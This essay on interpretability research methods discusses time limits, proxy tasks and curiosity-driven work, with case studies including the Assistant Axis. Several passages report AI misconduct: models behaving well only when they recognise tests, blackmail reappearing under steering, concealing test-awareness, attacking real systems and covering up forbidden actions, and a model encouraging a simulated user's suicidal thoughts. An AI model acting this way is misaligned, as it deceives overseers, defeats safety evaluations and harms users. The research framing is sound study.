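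For an exploratory project, the task can come after the insight, and it can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change to the model. The team asks whether success on the task would convince the researcher that the project had moved closer to its north star. It also wants the result to mean something outside interpretability. Suppose a researcher finds a part of an SAE that seems to represent the thought "this is a test". Showing that this part affects the model's activations is weak evidence. The team would be more impressed if the researcher built a steering vector (a direction to add to the activations while the model runs) from prompts about testing, and adding it changed how often the model resorted to blackmail.

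A proxy task can still mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on real strategic deception. The researcher therefore has to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal.

The team is less clear about how strict the limit is. Its main advice allows only one extension, because otherwise people "can waste many months in a rabbit hole that never leads anywhere". In its answers to objections, the team is happy for readers to treat the limit as a check-in after two weeks and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. It also accepts spending two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then two weeks on another, so someone could work on the same problem for a year without breaking the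 rule.

### A proxy task found afterwards

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also supervised by the team through MATS, wanted to know what a language model learns from training to reason at length before answering. They compared a reasoning model's predictions on text it had written with those of the base model, the version without that training. At each token (a word or piece of a word), they calculated the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as the probabilities differ.

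The models mostly agreed. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step. When Venhoff and Arcuschin supplied the "Wait" and let the base model continue, it backtracked fairly well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at doing so at the right time.

This suggested a test that they could hardly have planned at the start. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. They used the reasoning model only to determine when the base model should backtrack, and a steering vector to make it do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If the base model had lacked the skill to backtrack, better timing probably wouldn't have helped much.

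The project is a good example of what the team wants at the end of a time-box, but it is weaker evidence for having a time limit. The team calls its account stylised and doesn't say how long the exploration took. Researchers who choose a test after exploring also have some freedom to pick one that favours their idea. Venhoff and Arcuschin's test was still demanding, because the hybrid had to solve problems and could easily have failed.

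### A metric that kept improving

A time limit alone might not have prevented what went wrong with the team's SAE research in 2024. The parts that an SAE finds never add up exactly to the original activations. Researchers can put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how well the model still predicts text. The team compared SAE designs on this measure for a given number of active parts, and found designs that did better.

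Nanda's team had hoped that SAEs would provide an understandable description of any activation. The team feels it learned little about whether they would in the first six months after Anthropic published its influential SAE work in 2023. It found that SAEs did not fail when researchers applied them to the largest models. Perfect reconstruction would have been a fantastic result, but nobody expected it, and the team could not tell what a smaller reconstruction error implied about what SAEs could do.

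A researcher who asked every two weeks whether the numbers had improved would have asked about thirteen times in six months, and could have kept answering yes. The problem was exposed by asking whether SAEs did anything useful better than simpler methods.

The team predicted, for example, that a probe built on a few SAE parts would work better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training data, but this was mostly false. One later study by other researchers found SAEs better for detecting personal information, though worse when the data was only in English. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs were a good discovery tool but that the field was putting too much effort into them,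 and it moved most of its attention elsewhere.

This is the most convincing of the team's cases because it criticizes their own work, but its lesson is easy to overstate. The team could not have known what SAEs would be good for before anyone had scaled them up. A strict reviewer in 2023 might have ended the work after a month and missed the discoveries too. It would have been better to try one practical task in the first few weeks, which would have shown which hopes were realistic.

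### A month or two without a clear goal

Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, works more loosely. According to Nanda's team, his group takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is going on. Lindsey likes an objective task as a final check, but he finds such tasks less helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

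Work by Lindsey's group on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The group made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and used it to steer the model toward believing it was in real use. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

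The increase in blackmail showed the group that they had found something, but it would have been a bad target. Searching for the vector that produced the most blackmail would have made the model worse without showing how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Stopping the model from mentioning tests would have been a safer target but too loose, since many vectors did that without revealing the blackmail. The group had to keep experimenting to find out which result was meaningful.

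A longer example began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that chatbots play by default. Christina Lu led the project with Lindsey as her MATS mentor. The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before it noticed a pattern. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished work. The team had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, with 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for each character, then applied principal component analysis to the averages, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

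In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants. The characters' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearest end of this direction, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine. The models therefore seemed to organise characters largely by how much they resembled the Assistant.

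Lu and colleagues then measured the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and those of the other characters, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When they steered a model away from the Assistant, it became more likely to take on other identities. Some conversations had a similar effect without steering, especially those with emotionally vulnerable users or those in which users asked the model to reflect on its own workings. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced harmful and bizarre replies, without reducing the models' abilities, by keeping activations within a normal range along the axis.

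That last experiment is the kind of proxy task Nanda's team asks for, but it came late. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended the project after four weeks, possibly before anyone noticed the axis. Nanda's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu's team had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. The rule Nanda's team proposes doesn't require looking for them that early, so the conflict is mainly about how long free exploration should last.

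Nanda's team gives two reasons why Lindsey's group can explore for longer. The group is among the first to look inside new frontier models and has data that outsiders can't see, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. It also has excellent research taste. Nanda's team thinks these reasons justify relaxing the limits but doubts that they apply to many readers.

Early access explains the Sonnet 4.5 result better than it explains the Assistant Axis, since Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Privileged data also doesn't seem to be enough. Nanda's team read transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which few others could see, but found the work much less productive until they chose a tentative north star. They then looked for strange behaviour and for signs that the model knew it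 was being tested, and found some of both.

That leaves taste as the more important reason, and people can't easily judge their own. As a rough test, Nanda's team suggests that someone who has explored for several rounds without confirming anything interesting should consider a project that starts from a proxy task, and return to freer work later. For people early in their careers, the team often recommends a compromise of choosing a provisional task, exploring for a few days, and then changing the task if they have learned something better.

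### The objection from curiosity

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, says he thinks it is a mistake to choose research by its expected impact, by comparative advantage or by whether it will prove useful within ten years. He believes that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. He argues that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the biggest breakthroughs will matter, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

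David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a similar case using a different scientist, Galileo. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares useful interpretability work to the work of the Venetian glassmakers who ground lenses for spectacles. Galileo improved the newly invented spyglass and showed it to Venice's senators, who valued it for spotting distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

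A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and edited the post, replying that some questions matter more than others and that he didn't mean people should spend all their days on "idle random musings". The corrected story still supports Bau against anyone who demands a practical payoff. It is a weaker objection to a rule that asks researchers to step back and state their question, because Galileo could have stated his.

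Nanda's team thinks the most important insights may well come from exploration that nobody could have planned, and that strict time limits may sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this, but agree that part of the field should ideally explore without a plan. They argue that curiosity-driven work already gets more than its share because researchers enjoy it, so one more researcher would usually do more good by being pragmatic. They also accept longer limits where feedback is slower, such as when designing new model architectures.

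On this account, the main purpose of the two-week limit is to make researchers choose whether to continue, rather than drift into a third week. Months spent on a difficult idea can end in success or be wasted. The team thinks it is easy to persevere but hard to tell which ideas are great.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Suppose a researcher has 24 weeks and a good supply of directions to try. Each direction has a chance *a* of producing a discovery in the first two weeks, and a chance *b* of producing one in the six weeks after that. An early discovery is worth 1 and a late one is worth *v*. Leaving every direction after two weeks allows 12 attempts, with an expected value of 12*a*. Staying eight weeks with each allows three attempts, worth 3(*a* + *bv*). Patience is better when

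*bv* > 3*a*.

If early and late discoveries are equally likely, the late ones have to be worth more than three times as much. Ngo could reasonably answer that a theory like Darwin's is worth thousands of ordinary findings. But the calculation also understates the case for the limit, since nobody proposes abandoning a direction that already shows promise. The limit does the most damage when great ideas look just like bad ones for the first two weeks, and nobody has good figures for how often that happens.

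The team believes that many researchers persist too long with unproductive lines of work, though it gives no figures. Restless beginners and AI agents that give up too early are exceptions.

Even a generous time limit would not fully answer Ngo's objection. Any surprising prediction that came true would meet the team's demand for a test, and Darwin made many of those. Ngo worries more about which questions researchers choose. In later comments, he said he wants more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and less engineering that only improves current models. Rohin Shah, whom the team thanks for reaching many of its conclusions earlier, replied that most progress comes from modest improvements and that such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI. Another commenter objected that curiosity was also a main driver of the AI progress that created those risks.

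### Anthropic's change of priorities in 2026

A year later, Lindsey's own interpretability team at Anthropic had moved away from its previous main focus, a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to research that it expects to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science on how models think.

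One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss more of what it was doing. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

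This brings Anthropic closer to Nanda's team on which problems to choose. It doesn't settle how long to follow a puzzling result, since a researcher with an 18-month horizon can still lose two months to a tangent. It also doesn't show that Lindsey's loose style failed. Lindsey attributes the change largely to what the models can now do and to the demand for investigations. The Sonnet 4.5 work, which began as idle wondering, was already an investigation of this kind.

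Researchers can use a metric like the one in the SAE case without relying on it, as the team did with a recent tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore also tested the tool with AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.
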